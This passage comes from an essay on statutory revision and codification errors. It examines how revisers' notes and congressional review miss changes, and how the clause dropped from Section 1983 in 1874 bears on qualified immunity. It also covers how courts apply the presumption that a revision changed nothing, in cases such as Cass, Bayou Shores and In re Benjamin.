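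The disposition table would catch a missing section, but not a few words dropped from a section that survived. If someone had drawn one up in 1874, it would have listed the provision on territorial legislatures as "restated", even though the exception for Utah and Arizona was missing. A reader would have had to compare the two texts to find the omission.

The notes have a different weakness. The reviser writes them, so they explain only the changes that the reviser noticed and thought worth explaining. The missing "such" in the space title, for instance, has no note, so a reader who relied on the notes alone would not have learned of it.

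Outside comment can make up for some of this, because it brings in people who know how a provision works in practice. The Office of the Law Revision Counsel circulates a draft title informally and revises it in response to comments before preparing the bill. The Federal Maritime Commission and the Department of Transportation both commented at length on the shipping title. The Texas Legislative Council invites anyone interested to review its chapters, and says that outside review is necessary however careful its own staff are. Revisers are in effect asking for reports like those of Belknap's bureau chiefs, but before the legislature repeals the old law.

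The value of comment depends on who offers it. Durant's bill also went out to distinguished lawyers, and it still had hundreds of errors. The federal office lists "few advocates, many stakeholders" among its obstacles, along with turnover among congressional staff. Agencies have lawyers to read a long draft closely, but a person whose right depends on one exception in one section probably doesn't know the draft exists.

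If an error gets through, the office can propose a follow-up bill to correct the new title. Its website keeps the old sections and their earlier versions, so anyone can still compare them with the new title after the source law is repealed.

### One entry from the national parks title

Title 54 of the United States Code, on the National Park Service, became law in December 2014. The House Judiciary Committee's report on the bill is 105 pages long, and much of it consists of single-sentence explanations of changes. Sullivan quotes the one for the new section 101339, where "Service-wide" replaces "agency-wide" because "the provision applies only to the Service".

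Someone checking this entry would find the row for section 101339 in the source table, look up the old provision listed there, and work out what "agency" meant in it. The National Park Service is part of the Department of the Interior, and people call both agencies. If the old provision dealt only with the Service, "agency-wide" and "Service-wide" cover the same offices and no outcome changes. But if a court could reasonably have read "agency" as the whole department, the old text allowed two outcomes and the new text allows only the narrower one.

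The surrounding sections would probably settle the matter. If the old provision came from an act about the Park Service that placed every duty on the Service, the wider reading would be hard to defend. A definition of "agency" elsewhere in the same act could support the wider reading, so the reader would have to check for one. The Texas reviser sends people back to the statute book because quoting the old sentence alone would not be enough.

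The note makes this check much quicker because it identifies the changed word and gives a reason that is either true or false. If the reason given were only "for clarity", the reader would have to work out what had been unclear. The reader still has to open the old law to confirm that the provision applies only to the Service, because the note gives no proof of it. This substitution is very likely harmless, but establishing that takes several steps, and the report contains a great many entries.

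### What the legislature's vote adds

The last check is the legislature, which has to pass the revision before it becomes law. In Congress this is usually quick. The House takes up codification bills under suspension of the rules, a procedure that limits debate to forty minutes and forbids floor amendments. The Senate normally passes them by unanimous consent. Debates under the House procedure averaged thirteen and a half minutes in 2019 and 2020, so a modern codification may well get less time on the floor than the Revised Statutes did.

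The legal scholars Jesse Cross and Abbe Gluck studied how closely Congress reads these bills, partly by interviewing congressional staff, and published their research in 2020. Sullivan reports their finding that no committee held a hearing on any of the five most recently enacted codifications, and nobody in either chamber voted against one. Congress rarely amended them, and when it did, it made technical corrections or adopted revisions from the office's own comment process.

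A unanimous vote is weak evidence of neglect. The office chooses uncontroversial subjects, and a bill that leaves the law unchanged gives nobody a reason to oppose it. Most measures that reach the House floor go through under suspension of the rules anyway. The majority of them are short and routine, but the Title 54 bill had 187 pages, compared with about fifteen for the average statute in a Congress of the mid-2000s.

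Cross and Gluck found that the political staff they interviewed did not know about the office's editorial work, so they had no reason to check it. One interviewee described a "total lack of political will" around codification, since it doesn't win members votes at home. Cross and Gluck concluded that Congress does not care enough about the work to supervise it.

The vote gives the new text legal force but does little to find errors. By the time a bill reaches the floor, its accuracy depends almost entirely on the reviser's care and on whoever read the draft.

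### Provisions with no source

The weakness of the vote matters most where the reviser has written something new. The federal office sometimes adds a "no source" provision, its term for one that appears in no earlier law. Most are definitions. A reviser combining a dozen statutes may find it easier to define a term once and use it throughout. Sullivan, following Cross and Gluck, describes the practice as frequent.

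Some provisions with no source in earlier law are plainly harmless. Title 51, the space title, has one that defines "Administrator" as the head of NASA, which saves words and is hard to misread.

The shipping title's chapter on the liability of water carriers contains a definition of "carrier" that the office put together from language in several provisions of an older statute, the Harter Act. According to the revision note, the definition avoids repeating a list of persons in each section and "ensures that the list of persons is consistent in the chapter". This is good drafting if the old lists covered the same people in different words. But if one list was shorter than another, making them consistent gives somebody a duty or a protection they did not have before. A reviewer would need to compare the old lists to find out.

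An older example comes from Title 10, on the armed forces, which Congress enacted in 1956. The existing law set out when warrant officers could or must retire. It seemed to presuppose that they would then receive retired pay, but never stated this. The revisers added a section to "make explicit the entitlement". They were probably right about what Congress had meant, but under the outcome test the new section is neutral only if no court could reasonably have denied the pay before. A strict Texas reviser would have had to settle that question first or leave the gap in the new code.

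The office discloses these additions by marking them in its tables as having no source and giving the reason in a note. In the text of the code, however, they look exactly like provisions that Congress debated and wrote. Sullivan objects that unelected staff become the first authors of text that may turn out to matter, and that nobody in Congress is likely to notice. The reply is that Congress votes for the provision with the note in front of it, though this would be more convincing if members or their staff read the notes.

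### Whether errors have become rarer

Revisions today probably contain fewer errors than the 1874 revision did. Sullivan criticizes the process but accepts that today's work is more expert, more professional and easier to manage than Durant's, and that courts can take some comfort from this. The office is nonpartisan, and its head usually comes up through its own ranks. Its lawyers do this work as a career and take one title at a time, while Durant had nine months to cover all of federal law.

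Some later projects have also had far more people. For the Title 10 bill, the Defense Department assembled 52 lawyers and budgeted roughly $3 million.

Delay may also help. The space title took three attempts, and each one gave people another chance to read it. But while a bill waits, Congress keeps amending the statutes it restates, so the Office of the Law Revision Counsel has to keep updating the bill, and each update can introduce a new mistake. The Office counts these constant updates among its practical difficulties.

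Congress's indifference can be an argument for giving the work to people with no party interest in the result, since nobody is going to check thousands of small edits for political tricks. This helps against deliberate changes, but it does less to prevent honest mistakes, which is what the known errors of 1874 look like.

The claim that errors have become rarer is plausible, but it is based on how the work is organised rather than on a count. Sullivan writes that how well the office keeps to its mandate is "difficult to measure", and gives no error rate. According to the office's own slides, follow-up bills correct errors found in the original codification, but the slides don't include a number.

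Errors would be hard to count. Comparing the words is easy, but nearly all of them change on purpose, so someone who knows the subject has to judge whether each change could alter the result of a case. Counting corrections is simpler but can mislead, since a title may have many corrections only because its readers were careful. Some errors also take a long time to surface. About forty years passed before the Supreme Court confirmed that editors had been wrong to drop the small-town banks' insurance provision.

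## The clause dropped from the federal civil rights statute

The main statute for suing state and local officials who violate the Constitution began as section 1 of the Civil Rights Act of 1871. Congress passed it because violence against Black citizens and their allies in the South was going unpunished, often with the help of local police and judges. Three years later the Revised Statutes restated the section without sixteen of its words, and Congress did not restore them when it corrected the Revised Statutes in 1875 and 1877. Lawyers now disagree over whether those words ruled out qualified immunity, a defence that saves many officials from paying damages.

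### The two texts

The section is now 42 U.S.C. 1983, and lawyers call it Section 1983. It applies to people who act "under color of" state law, meaning they use power that the state's laws or practices give them, even if they misuse it.

| | Act of 1871 | Revised Statutes, 1874 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is liable | "any person" | "Every person" |
| Acting under color of | "any law, statute, ordinance, regulation, custom, or usage of any State" | "any statute, ordinance, regulation, custom, or usage, of any State or Territory" |
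| Rights protected | Those "secured by the Constitution" | Those "secured by the Constitution and laws" |
| Contrary state law | The person is liable despite "any such law, statute, ordinance, regulation, custom, or usage of the State" | No equivalent |

Reinert (2023), in *Qualified Immunity's Flawed Foundation*, named the words in the last row the Notwithstanding Clause because they ended with "to the contrary notwithstanding". The commissioners who drafted the revision cited the 1871 act in the margin but did not explain the omission of the clause.

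Unlike the Oregon bank's insurance provision, the clause cannot be restored simply by producing the original act, in this case the one from 1871. Congress has not enacted Title 42 itself, so a court can look behind it to the statute that Congress passed. But that statute is the 1874 revision, which repealed the 1871 text.

### What qualified immunity is

Section 1983 contains no exception for officials who meant well, but the Supreme Court has allowed them a defence since 1967. Under the current rule, an official sued for damages does not have to pay if he or she acted reasonably in light of "clearly established" law. In practice, the person suing usually needs an earlier decision that held similar conduct unlawful.

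Reinert gives the example of jail officers who knew a prisoner was suicidal and did not intervene as he killed himself. A federal appeals court gave them immunity in 2021. Courts may also grant immunity without deciding whether the official broke the law, which leaves the next person with the same complaint still without a precedent to cite.

The defence comes from *Pierson v. Ray* (1967), a suit against police officers in Mississippi. The Supreme Court held that officers who made an arrest in good faith and with probable cause had a defence at common law, the body of rules that judges develop case by case. The Court presumed that Congress would have said so in 1871 if it had wanted to abolish such defences. Later decisions replaced good faith with the "clearly established" test. The Court acknowledged in 1987 that it had "completely reformulated" the doctrine on principles not found in the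 common law.

### Reinert's argument

Reinert's case against immunity from the missing clause has four premises:

1. The Supreme Court based immunity on the presumption that Congress leaves common-law defences in place unless it clearly displaces them.
2. Congress did displace them in 1871, because a state's "custom, or usage" included its common law.
3. The reviser who removed the clause had no authority to change the law.
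4. The Court created the immunity from the shortened text and never considered the original.

If all this is right, the Court inferred from Congress's silence something that Congress had expressly rejected. Reinert also attacks the presumption itself, arguing that courts had mostly used it to protect people's existing common-law rights from new statutes, and that before 1871 they had never used it to add a defence to a right created by statute. This second argument doesn't depend on the clause having existed.

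The evidence that "custom, or usage" included common law is fairly good. Senator Allen Thurman, who opposed the bill, described custom or usage in the debates as something "which has become the common law". Other opponents complained that a judge would owe damages for a ruling "however honest and conscientious that decision may be", meaning that good faith would be no defence. Opponents of a bill have a reason to exaggerate its effects, but Reinert finds no supporter who assured them otherwise.

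The premise about authority needs qualifying because, as Jaicomo and Nelson point out in *Section 1983 (Still) Displaces Qualified Immunity* (2026), the clause was already missing from the commissioners' draft of 1872. The 1866 act allowed those commissioners to "amend the imperfections of the original text" if they explained any substantive change in a comment, whereas Durant had no power to alter the law.

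Reinert's last premise accurately describes the Court's reasoning, but the clause was never hidden. According to Jaicomo and Nelson, at least eleven Supreme Court majority opinions have quoted or discussed it, beginning in 1883. One of them, *Butz v. Economou* (1978), was about the immunity of officials. The plaintiffs in *Pierson* cited the clause in their brief as evidence that Congress intended no immunity, but the Court's opinion did not mention it.

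Reinert concedes that the clause is "not formally positive law", because Congress enacted the text without it. Reinert therefore uses the clause as evidence of what Congress meant in 1871, not as a rule still in force.

### What judges have done with it

Don Willett, a judge on the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, took up the argument in *Rogers v. Jarrett* (2023). He wrote the majority opinion and a separate concurrence about Reinert's article, according to Law360's *5th Circ. Concurrence May Help Erode Qualified Immunity*. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Codifiers' Errors and 42 U.S.C. 1983* (2023) reports that he called the argument "game-changing" and suggested that courts had been "construing the wrong version" of the statute for nearly all of its history. The second remark goes too far if he meant that the 1871 text is still the law. Courts have been applying the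 version that Congress enacted in 1874, though perhaps without enough attention to its origin.

A concurrence does not bind anyone, and an appeals court can't overrule the Supreme Court. The other opinions that Jaicomo and Nelson collect aren't binding either. In those, judges on three more appeals courts raised the clause in dissents or partial concurrences. Justice Sonia Sotomayor mentioned the clause in a footnote in 2024, when the Supreme Court declined to hear an immunity case. That year a federal trial judge in Mississippi wrote that there was "no decisive judgment" yet on the omission and hoped that scholars would keep investigating.

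In 2025 Justice Clarence Thomas, who has himself questioned the Court's immunity doctrine, left the clause out when he quoted the original text of Section 1983 in a case about Planned Parenthood. The Court has continued to apply the doctrine. Techdirt's *Sotomayor Trashes SCOTUS Majority For Cherry-Picking Qualified Immunity Cases To Reverse* (2026) covers Justice Sotomayor's complaint that summer about which immunity rulings the majority chooses to overturn.

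### Whether the clause reached immunities at all

Critics of Reinert, including Adam Richardson, rely on the word "such". The clause displaced "any such law", and the only laws mentioned before it were those under color of which the official had acted. If a state statute forbade Black citizens to testify, an official who enforced it couldn't use that statute as a defense. But a common-law rule that excuses honest mistakes is not a law the official was enforcing, so on this reading the clause didn't displace it. The whole argument may depend on "such", although dropping the same word from the space title probably changed nothing there.

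Jaicomo and Nelson accept that "such" refers to what comes before, but argue that it refers to the entire list of kinds of state law, not just to the particular law that the official used. The civil rights acts of 1866 and 1870, on which Congress modelled the clause, displaced "any law" to the contrary and had no earlier list for a "such" to refer to. Samuel Shellabarger, the congressman who added the word in 1871, otherwise broadened the draft he was working from, and he used "such" in this way 48 times in the act. It would be odd if he had used one of them to narrow the clause so drastically.

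This answer is good but not conclusive. A drafter's habits can show that the broad reading is natural without showing that the narrow reading is unreasonable, and the narrow one fits the sentence at least as well.

Another objection is that the common law did not belong to the states. Under *Swift v. Tyson* (1842), federal courts treated parts of the common law as "general" law that no particular government had made, so a clause about the usage "of the State" might not cover a defence based on it. Reinert replies that federal courts used general law mainly in commercial disputes, and treated the liability of cities and states for injuries as a local matter. He found no case before 1871 in which anyone raised *Swift* over a common-law injury claim. He accepts that some immunities had other sources. For example, the Supreme Court based legislators' immunity partly on British tradition and the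 federal constitution.

In *Official Immunity at the Founding* (2023), Judge Andrew Oldham would instead ask whether officials had constitutional immunities in 1791, because many of the rights that people enforce under Section 1983 come from the Bill of Rights. If they did, the clause could not have removed those immunities, because Congress can't repeal part of the Constitution by statute. But this defence of immunity needs its own historical proof, and *Pierson* did not rely on it.

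Historians of the common law also disagree about whether there was any immunity for the clause to displace. Scott Keller has argued that officers in 1871 had at least qualified immunity. The law professor William Baude replied on The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, that the older protection covered tasks such as assessing taxes and running elections, but not ordinary police work. If Baude is right, *Pierson* was wrong about the common law, and the clause isn't needed to show that. The clause matters most if Keller is right, because Congress would then have had a real defence to abolish.

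### Whether cutting it changed anything

Reinert treats the deletion as a mistake. Jaicomo and Nelson think the commissioners deliberately cut the clause to save space, without changing the law. Both work for the Institute for Justice, a law firm that campaigns against official immunity, and they conclude that Section 1983 still rules out that immunity. But their account of the deletion doesn't depend on that conclusion.

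Clauses of this kind were very common in the nineteenth century. Legislatures added them to stop courts from straining to reconcile new statutes with old law. Alabama's session laws of 1849 contain more than seventy. State revisers later removed them routinely. In 1840, for example, New Hampshire made railroads pay for fires that their engines caused, "any law, usage or custom to the contrary notwithstanding". A revision soon dropped the quoted words, and for decades the state's courts continued to hold railroads liable regardless of fault, without mentioning the cut.

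The federal commissioners reduced more than 13,000 pages of statutes to fewer than 2,700. They removed nearly identical clauses from the civil rights acts of 1866 and 1870, so an accident is unlikely. They commented on other changes to those acts but not on this one, so they presumably thought it made no difference. Durant restored the original meaning in well over a hundred places but left this section as it was. In the House, William Lawrence compared old and new versions of several civil rights provisions, including this one, and called their revision a "fair specimen" of the work, and nobody objected. In 1968 the Supreme Court called the loss of a matching clause from a neighbouring section, on property rights, "immaterial".

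This makes deliberate shortening the most likely explanation, but it is weaker evidence that the shortening was harmless. Jaicomo and Nelson found no sign that anyone in Congress considered this omission. They also found that Congress restored a similar clause to the bankruptcy law after the commissioners had cut it, apparently because courts might otherwise have missed the clause's point. So Congress did not consider all such clauses useless.

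Their best court decision has the same difficulty. In *Lehman v. Warren* (1875), a man had sold cotton under an Alabama statute that let him keep ownership until the buyer paid. The buyer's creditors claimed the cotton under a common-law rule that ownership passed on delivery. The original statute had overridden any contrary "law, custom or usage", but the revisers had dropped that clause. The court ruled for the seller and held that dropping the clause "does not lessen its significance" as a guide to what the legislature meant. The decision supports using a dropped clause to interpret a statute, but it also suggests that the clause was still useful to a judge in a contested case.

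Suppose an officer makes an unlawful arrest in good faith. If the clause covered common-law defences, the 1871 text clearly made the officer liable. The 1874 text also makes "every person" liable, but without the clause a court could presume that Congress had kept the old defences, as the Supreme Court did in *Pierson*. If that presumption was reasonable, the cut changed the law under the outcome test, even if unintentionally, because it allowed an outcome that the original had excluded. Jaicomo and Nelson have to argue that the presumption was unreasonable even on the shorter text. On the critics' narrow reading of "such", both texts left the question open, so the cut changed nothing.

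The commissioners may have made the same misjudgment as the Texas revisers who cut "immediately" from the Family Code. In both cases, the deleted words looked redundant to people who already knew what the sentence meant.

### Congress voted for the shorter text

Baude opposes qualified immunity, but in a Volokh Conspiracy post on codifiers' errors he doubted that the dropped clause could help defeat it. The revision that removed the clause also added "and laws" to the rights that Section 1983 protects, probably by mistake too. Yet in *Maine v. Thiboutot* (1980) the Supreme Court enforced the words as written and allowed people to sue over violations of federal statutes as well as the Constitution, a decision it reaffirmed in June 2023. Baude argues that if courts must follow the revisers' mistaken addition, they should presumably follow the mistaken deletion as well.

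Jaicomo and Nelson answered him the next month in a letter that he published. They argued that courts presume that changes in the 1874 revision were not substantive unless Congress clearly said otherwise. They also distinguished *Thiboutot*, where the Court applied words that were in the statute, from qualified immunity, which the Court added on a theory about what Congress had wanted in 1871. In *Jaicomo and Nelson Respond to Codifiers' Errors*, Baude replied only that he already found the historical case for immunity very weak, and left readers to judge how much the repealed clause added.

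Baude's comparison is convincing against anyone who wants to apply the clause as law, but it is less damaging to Reinert's narrower use of the clause. *Pierson* depends on a claim about what the Congress of 1871 intended, and the words that Congress enacted are evidence of its intent whether or not they are still in force. Sullivan reaches a similar result with a rule that courts may not fill a silence in the new text in a way that contradicts the old text. A defender of immunity could still say that the Congress of 1874 is the one that matters, because it enacted the words that courts now apply.

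### The weight of precedent

Even if *Pierson* was wrong, the Supreme Court may decline to reopen it. The Court is especially reluctant to overrule its readings of statutes, since Congress can amend a statute if it dislikes the result. Congress amended Section 1983 in 1996 to give judges more protection, but left qualified immunity as it was. Police forces, cities and insurers have planned around the defence for decades. Reinert accepts that abolishing the defence would probably mean more lawsuits and larger awards.

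He replies that the Court is less reluctant in practice than in theory. By one count, it overruled or materially changed its readings of statutes eighty times between 1961 and 1988. One of those decisions partly overruled a 1961 reading of Section 1983 after only seventeen years.

*Qualified Immunity and Statutory Interpretation*, a response to Baude's earlier work, defends the precedents differently. It argues that the Court has praised the common law of 1871 while deciding immunity cases on modern policy, so correcting the history would not remove the doctrine's real basis. This is hard to dispute as a description, given what the Court wrote in 1987, but it is more awkward as a justification because it gives up the claim that Congress chose the immunity.

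### Why the question came so late

Lawyers could have compared the two texts at any time after 1874, since the revision cited the original. For many decades they had little reason to, because courts commonly applied Section 1983 without any immunity, and a clause ruling out immunities would have changed few results. In 1915, for example, the Supreme Court upheld damages against election officials without discussing their defence of good faith. The Court first read an immunity into the section in 1951, for legislators, and extended one to the police in 1967.

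A reviser in 1872 could therefore have tested the shorter text against every kind of lawsuit then common and found no difference. The difference, if there is one, appeared only when a court adopted a new way of reading the remaining words. A reviser can't find this kind of problem by checking the text against current practice, and would have to ask what the deleted words were meant to prevent and whether the new text still prevented it.

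By the time Reinert asked that question, nobody who had worked on the revision could answer, and more than fifty years of decisions stood in the way of a correction. Without a note, the dispute has been harder to settle. Jaicomo and Nelson infer from the silence that the commissioners thought the cut trivial, while Reinert infers an error. A marginal comment in 1872 calling the words redundant would at least have shown why they were cut, and might have prompted someone in Congress to disagree.

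## Courts that presume a revision changed nothing

Jaicomo and Nelson's reply to Baude relied on the presumption of no change, the rule that a revised statute keeps its old meaning unless the legislature clearly expressed an intent to change it. Federal courts have applied this rule since the nineteenth century, mostly to ambiguous wording. They disagree about what to do when the new wording is clear but was a mistake.

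### From *Ryder* to *Finley*

In *Florida Agency for Health Care Administration v. Bayou Shores SNF, LLC* (2016), the Eleventh Circuit looked for the origin of the rule and found no case older than a New York decision of 1805. That decision held that a "mere change of phraseology" in a revision does not alter settled law unless the new phrase plainly shows that the legislature meant it to. The Supreme Court adopted a similar rule in *Stewart v. Kahn*, around 1870, but Sullivan points out that the same opinion also called the omitted parts of a replaced act "annulled". A court following both statements has to decide whether missing words are a change of phrase or an omission, and the clause dropped from the civil rights statute could be either.

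The usual statement of the rule comes from *United States v. Ryder* (1884), decided ten years after the Revised Statutes. Courts would not infer that a legislature revising the laws "intended to change their policy, unless such intention be clearly expressed". *Anderson v. Pacific Coast Steamship Co.* (1912) replaced "policy" with "effect", and later decisions quote that broader version. Moving a deadline by a month may not change a law's policy, but it changes the law's effect on anyone who files in that month.

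Many of the later cases concerned the new titles on crimes and on the courts that Congress enacted in 1948. One was about where a patent owner could sue. A general section allowed more choices of court than the patent section, but the Supreme Court had held in 1942 that patent owners could use only the patent section. The 1948 revision rearranged these provisions. In *Fourco Glass Co. v. Transmirra Products Corp.* (1957) the Court held that the 1942 rule still applied, because neither the legislative history nor the revisers' notes indicated a change.

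In *Muniz v. Hoffman* (1975), a San Francisco printers' union and its officers sought a jury trial for criminal contempt after they disobeyed court orders in a newspaper dispute. Both sides apparently agreed that they would have had no right to one before 1948. The union argued that that year's new criminal code had created the right by rewording a section of an older labour law. The reviser's note to that section listed in detail the words removed and added, but didn't mention a new right to a jury. The Court found it "not tenable" that such a careful note would have left out such an important change.

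Justice Antonin Scalia, who became the best-known advocate of following clear statutory text, wrote the opinion in *Finley v. United States* (1989). The plaintiff was suing the federal government for an injury and wanted to add other defendants, over whom the federal court had no separate authority. She relied on words that the 1948 revision had changed. Scalia applied the presumption and found "no suggestion, much less a clear expression" that this "minor rewording" had altered the law. According to Sullivan, the Supreme Court has not directly addressed the general problem since, although it has continued to cite the rule in cases about the 1948 court provisions.

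### What the presumption assumes

One reason courts give for the presumption is that revisers have no authority to change the law. The Eleventh Circuit stressed that the Office of the Law Revision Counsel cannot alter the jurisdiction of federal courts. Revisers' lack of authority makes an unexplained change more likely to be a mistake than a decision. But Congress has that authority and votes for the revised text, so this reason can't explain on its own why courts should follow the old meaning over the enacted words. Some revisers, such as the commissioners of 1866, also had more power than this argument assumes.

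Courts also rely on the legislature's own statement that it meant no change. That statement carries the most weight when it is a no-change clause, because the clause is itself law. It carries less when it appears only in a committee report or a reviser's note, as in most of the Supreme Court's cases. The Court wrote in *Muniz* that the nature of revision requires judges to give such disavowals "particular force". Still, legislators who intend no change can enact words that change the law.

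The third reason is that nobody in the legislature examined the wording. Cross and Gluck's interviews with congressional staff support this claim about Congress. But it is an unusual argument for a court to accept, since judges enforce long spending bills without asking who read them. Sullivan replies that politicians fight over what goes into a spending bill until it passes, so somebody reads the parts that matter. This contrast between spending bills and revisions is probably right in general, but people read some provisions of a revision more closely than others.

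### Four and a half years or five

The U.S. Supreme Court case *Cass v. United States* (1974) concerned readjustment pay, a lump sum for military reservists released from active duty against their will. To qualify, a reservist needed "at least five years of continuous active duty". The payment was two months' basic pay for each year served, up to a cap. A rounding clause counted part of a year as a whole year if it was six months or more, and ignored it otherwise.

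The source law applied this clause for "purposes of computing the amount of the readjustment payment". The enacted code applied it "for the purposes of this subsection", which contained both the formula and the five-year minimum. Suppose three captains each earn $1,000 a month in basic pay.

| Continuous service | Rounding applies to the amount only | Rounding applies to the whole subsection |
|---|---|---|
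| 4 years 7 months | Under five years, so no payment | Counts as 5 years: $10,000 |
| 5 years 4 months | Counts as 5 years: $10,000 | The same |
| 5 years 7 months | Counts as 6 years: $12,000 | The same |

The change matters only to reservists with four and a half to five years of service. Cass, an Army captain, was one of them, as were three Marine Corps captains who brought similar suits.

Congress had dealt with this problem in 1956, when it created the payment. The House bill applied the rounding clause "for the purposes of this subsection". The Comptroller General, the head of Congress's audit office, warned the Senate that this appeared to reduce the minimum to four years and six months. The Senate narrowed the wording, and the House agreed the same day. Congress raised the payments in June 1962 and kept the narrower wording. Less than three months later, it passed a bill updating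 the military title of the code, and that bill again used the phrase the Comptroller General had warned against.

The lower courts had split over the new text. The Court of Claims, which heard money claims against the government, thought it clearly helped the reservists, and suggested that Congress had gone back to the 1956 House wording knowing how the Comptroller General read it. The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, thought it clearly did not. The Supreme Court decided that a reasonable reader could read the text either way, because the rounding clause seemed to conflict with the words "at least". It then turned to the history.

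The committees that handled the 1962 code bill had written that the bill made no substantive change. They had not discussed the minimum service requirement or the cost of lowering it. The House wording of 1956 did not help the captains either, because the sponsor of the 1956 bill had told the House that the minimum was five years. The Court concluded that the old rule survived, so the captains got nothing. Justice Douglas dissented.

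The captains also argued that lowering the minimum by six months was not a substantive change, because the payment was meant to encourage people to stay beyond a first enlistment and anyone with four and a half years had already done so. The Court answered that choosing the number was up to the legislature and that the lower number would cost a good deal more money. Under the outcome test, the change was also substantive. For a captain with four years and seven months, the source law allowed only one outcome, no payment, while the code's wording allowed either payment or no payment.

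*Cass* also gives some support to the claim that nobody examined the wording. The armed services committees had written the pay rules, but the code bill went to the judiciary committees. A specialist who read the phrase in 1956 had seen the problem at once, but in 1962 the bill apparently did not reach anyone who would have noticed it.

### Silence in the reviser's notes

The U.S. Supreme Court emphasized that "the revisers expressly stated" that their changes would have no substantive effect. The statements it quoted came from the Senate and House committee reports. The Court understandably attributed them to the revisers, since committees tend to adopt the reviser's explanation. But both statements were about the whole bill and neither mentioned the rounding clause, so the evidence, much as in *Muniz*, was a general assurance and silence about the particular change.

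Under this approach, a court is most willing to undo changes that the reviser didn't notice. The reviser writes no note about such a change, and the court takes the missing note as a sign that the old law continues. This is a sensible way to treat accidents, and it also removes any advantage in hiding a change from the legislature, because a deliberately hidden change would have no note either and the court would treat it the same way.

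A note that wrongly calls a change harmless is harder for a court to deal with. If a reviser writes that a new word means the same as the old one, the note is good evidence that nobody intended to change the meaning. But it is also evidence that somebody compared the two words and chose the new one, so the court can no longer say that nobody examined the wording. The Texas revisers who explained that "preceding" means "immediately preceding" had made such a comparison.

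In *Muniz*, the Court expected to find a reviser's note if the law had changed, which implies that a note announcing a change could help to show a "clearly expressed" intent. But few people in Congress read the notes. Oddly, then, a change that no legislator knew about could take effect if the reviser had disclosed it, but not if the reviser had missed it.

Sullivan objects that the whole line of cases disregards 1 U.S.C. 204(a), which makes an enacted title the legal evidence of the law. On this view, *Cass* lets repealed words override words in force. The criticism fits some of the Court's language, since the Court approved of consulting legislative history however clear the text may look. But it applies less well to the decision itself, because the Court first found the text ambiguous. The captains would also have gone unpaid under Sullivan's own rule, which does not allow an ambiguous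 code to contradict the original statute.

### The Fourth Circuit's two conditions

In *Washington-Dulles Transportation v. Metropolitan Washington Airports Authority* (2001), the Fourth Circuit, which covers Virginia and neighbouring states, turned the reasoning of *Cass* into a general test. As Sullivan quotes it, the original statute prevails over an enacted title if two conditions hold:

1. The meaning of the original was "clear and quite different from" the meaning that someone now claims for the code.
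2. The revisers "expressly stated" that their changes in language would have no substantive effect.

Revisers nearly always make such a statement, so the second condition excludes few cases. The first excludes more, because an ambiguous original cannot displace the code, and there is nothing to displace when the two texts probably mean the same thing, as with the missing "such" in the space title.

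Neither condition of the Fourth Circuit's test requires the code's wording to be ambiguous. In *Cass*, the Supreme Court found the wording ambiguous before it looked at the history. Taken literally, the Fourth Circuit's test lets a repealed statute override one in force, even when both are clear.

Other courts have been less careful. In 2010 a federal trial court in Washington, D.C., said it was applying the Fourth Circuit's rule, but said that the Statutes at Large control wherever they differ from the code. That version omits both of the rule's conditions and would leave little reason to enact a title. At the other extreme, Sullivan lists courts that refuse to consult the original once a title has been enacted.

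### When Congress enacts the mistake

Bayou Shores was a nursing home in St. Petersburg, Florida, that earned more than 90 percent of its revenue from Medicare and Medicaid, the public health insurance programmes. Inspectors found serious failings there three times in 2014. The third time, staff had let a mentally impaired resident leave alone on a hot day, and he turned up at a bus station. The federal health department told the home that its Medicare agreement would end on 3 August. The home sued, and a trial court dismissed the suit because the home had not finished its appeal within the department. About an hour later the home filed for bankruptcy, and the bankruptcy court ordered the government to keep paying.

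The bankruptcy court's power to do this depended on a cross-reference. In 1939 Congress barred suits under "section 24 of the Judicial Code" over Social Security claims, and it later applied the same bar to Medicare. Section 24 gave the federal trial courts almost all their powers, including their power over bankruptcy. People with claims had to take them to the agency first and then use a special route to court.

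In 1948 Congress divided section 24 among many sections of Title 28. Section 1331 covered cases about federal law, section 1334 covered bankruptcy, and section 1346 covered suits against the government. The Social Security bar continued to refer to section 24 until 1976, when the editors of the code replaced the reference with "sections 1331 or 1346 of title 28", which left out bankruptcy. Their note in the 1982 edition listed all the sections that had replaced section 24, including section 1334, but the text above the note still named only sections 1331 and 1346.

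The slip had no legal force at first, because the bar is in Title 42, which Congress had not enacted as law, and the 1939 wording still applied. In 1984 Congress amended the Social Security Act and copied the editors' two section numbers into it. The change was one of many technical corrections in a large act on taxes and spending. A neighbouring section provided that "none of such amendments shall be construed as changing or affecting any right".

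The Eleventh Circuit held that the bankruptcy court had no power to hear the case. Congress had enacted the error, but the court thought this didn't matter because Congress had expressed no wish, in the act or its history, to give bankruptcy judges authority over Medicare. Bayou Shores argued that some of the other "technical" corrections were substantive. One extended a crime of impersonation from divorced wives to divorced husbands. The court thought these changes probably just matched earlier amendments. Even if they didn't, it wrote, inferring such a large change from these small ones was like finding "a few hidden firecrackers" and inferring "the presence of an atomic bomb".

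The Treasury, the Social Security Administration and the agency that ran Medicare all helped to prepare the corrections, so experts did examine this wording. The agencies had strong reason to object if they saw that bankruptcy judges might take over their cases. Their silence is good evidence that no one intended the change, but it also shows that expert readers can miss a wrong number in a list.

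In lawsuits between citizens of different states, three other appeals courts had already read the bar as covering more than the two sections it names. The Ninth Circuit had held in 1991 that the bar did not cover bankruptcy. Bayou Shores asked the Supreme Court to take up the question, and the Department of Justice opposed the request in its *Brief for the Federal Respondent in Opposition*.

### "No more, no less"

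In *In re Benjamin* (2019), the Fifth Circuit, the appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, rejected the Eleventh Circuit's reading. Kenneth Benjamin was the designated beneficiary of his sister's disability benefits. The Social Security Administration decided that it had overpaid by $19,286.90 after she went back to work. It took about $6,000 from his own benefits before ruling on his waiver request, although its regulations required it to rule first. Benjamin later went bankrupt and tried to get the money back in bankruptcy court.

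The Fifth Circuit held that the bar covers suits under sections 1331 and 1346, "no more, no less". It accepted the presumption of no change but said that a clear indication from Congress overrides it, and that the words of the statute are the best indication. It quoted a treatise by Scalia and Bryan Garner, which says that new text governs where it "clearly makes a change", even if the legislature said it intended no change. The Texas Supreme Court took a similar position in *Fleming Foods* (1999).

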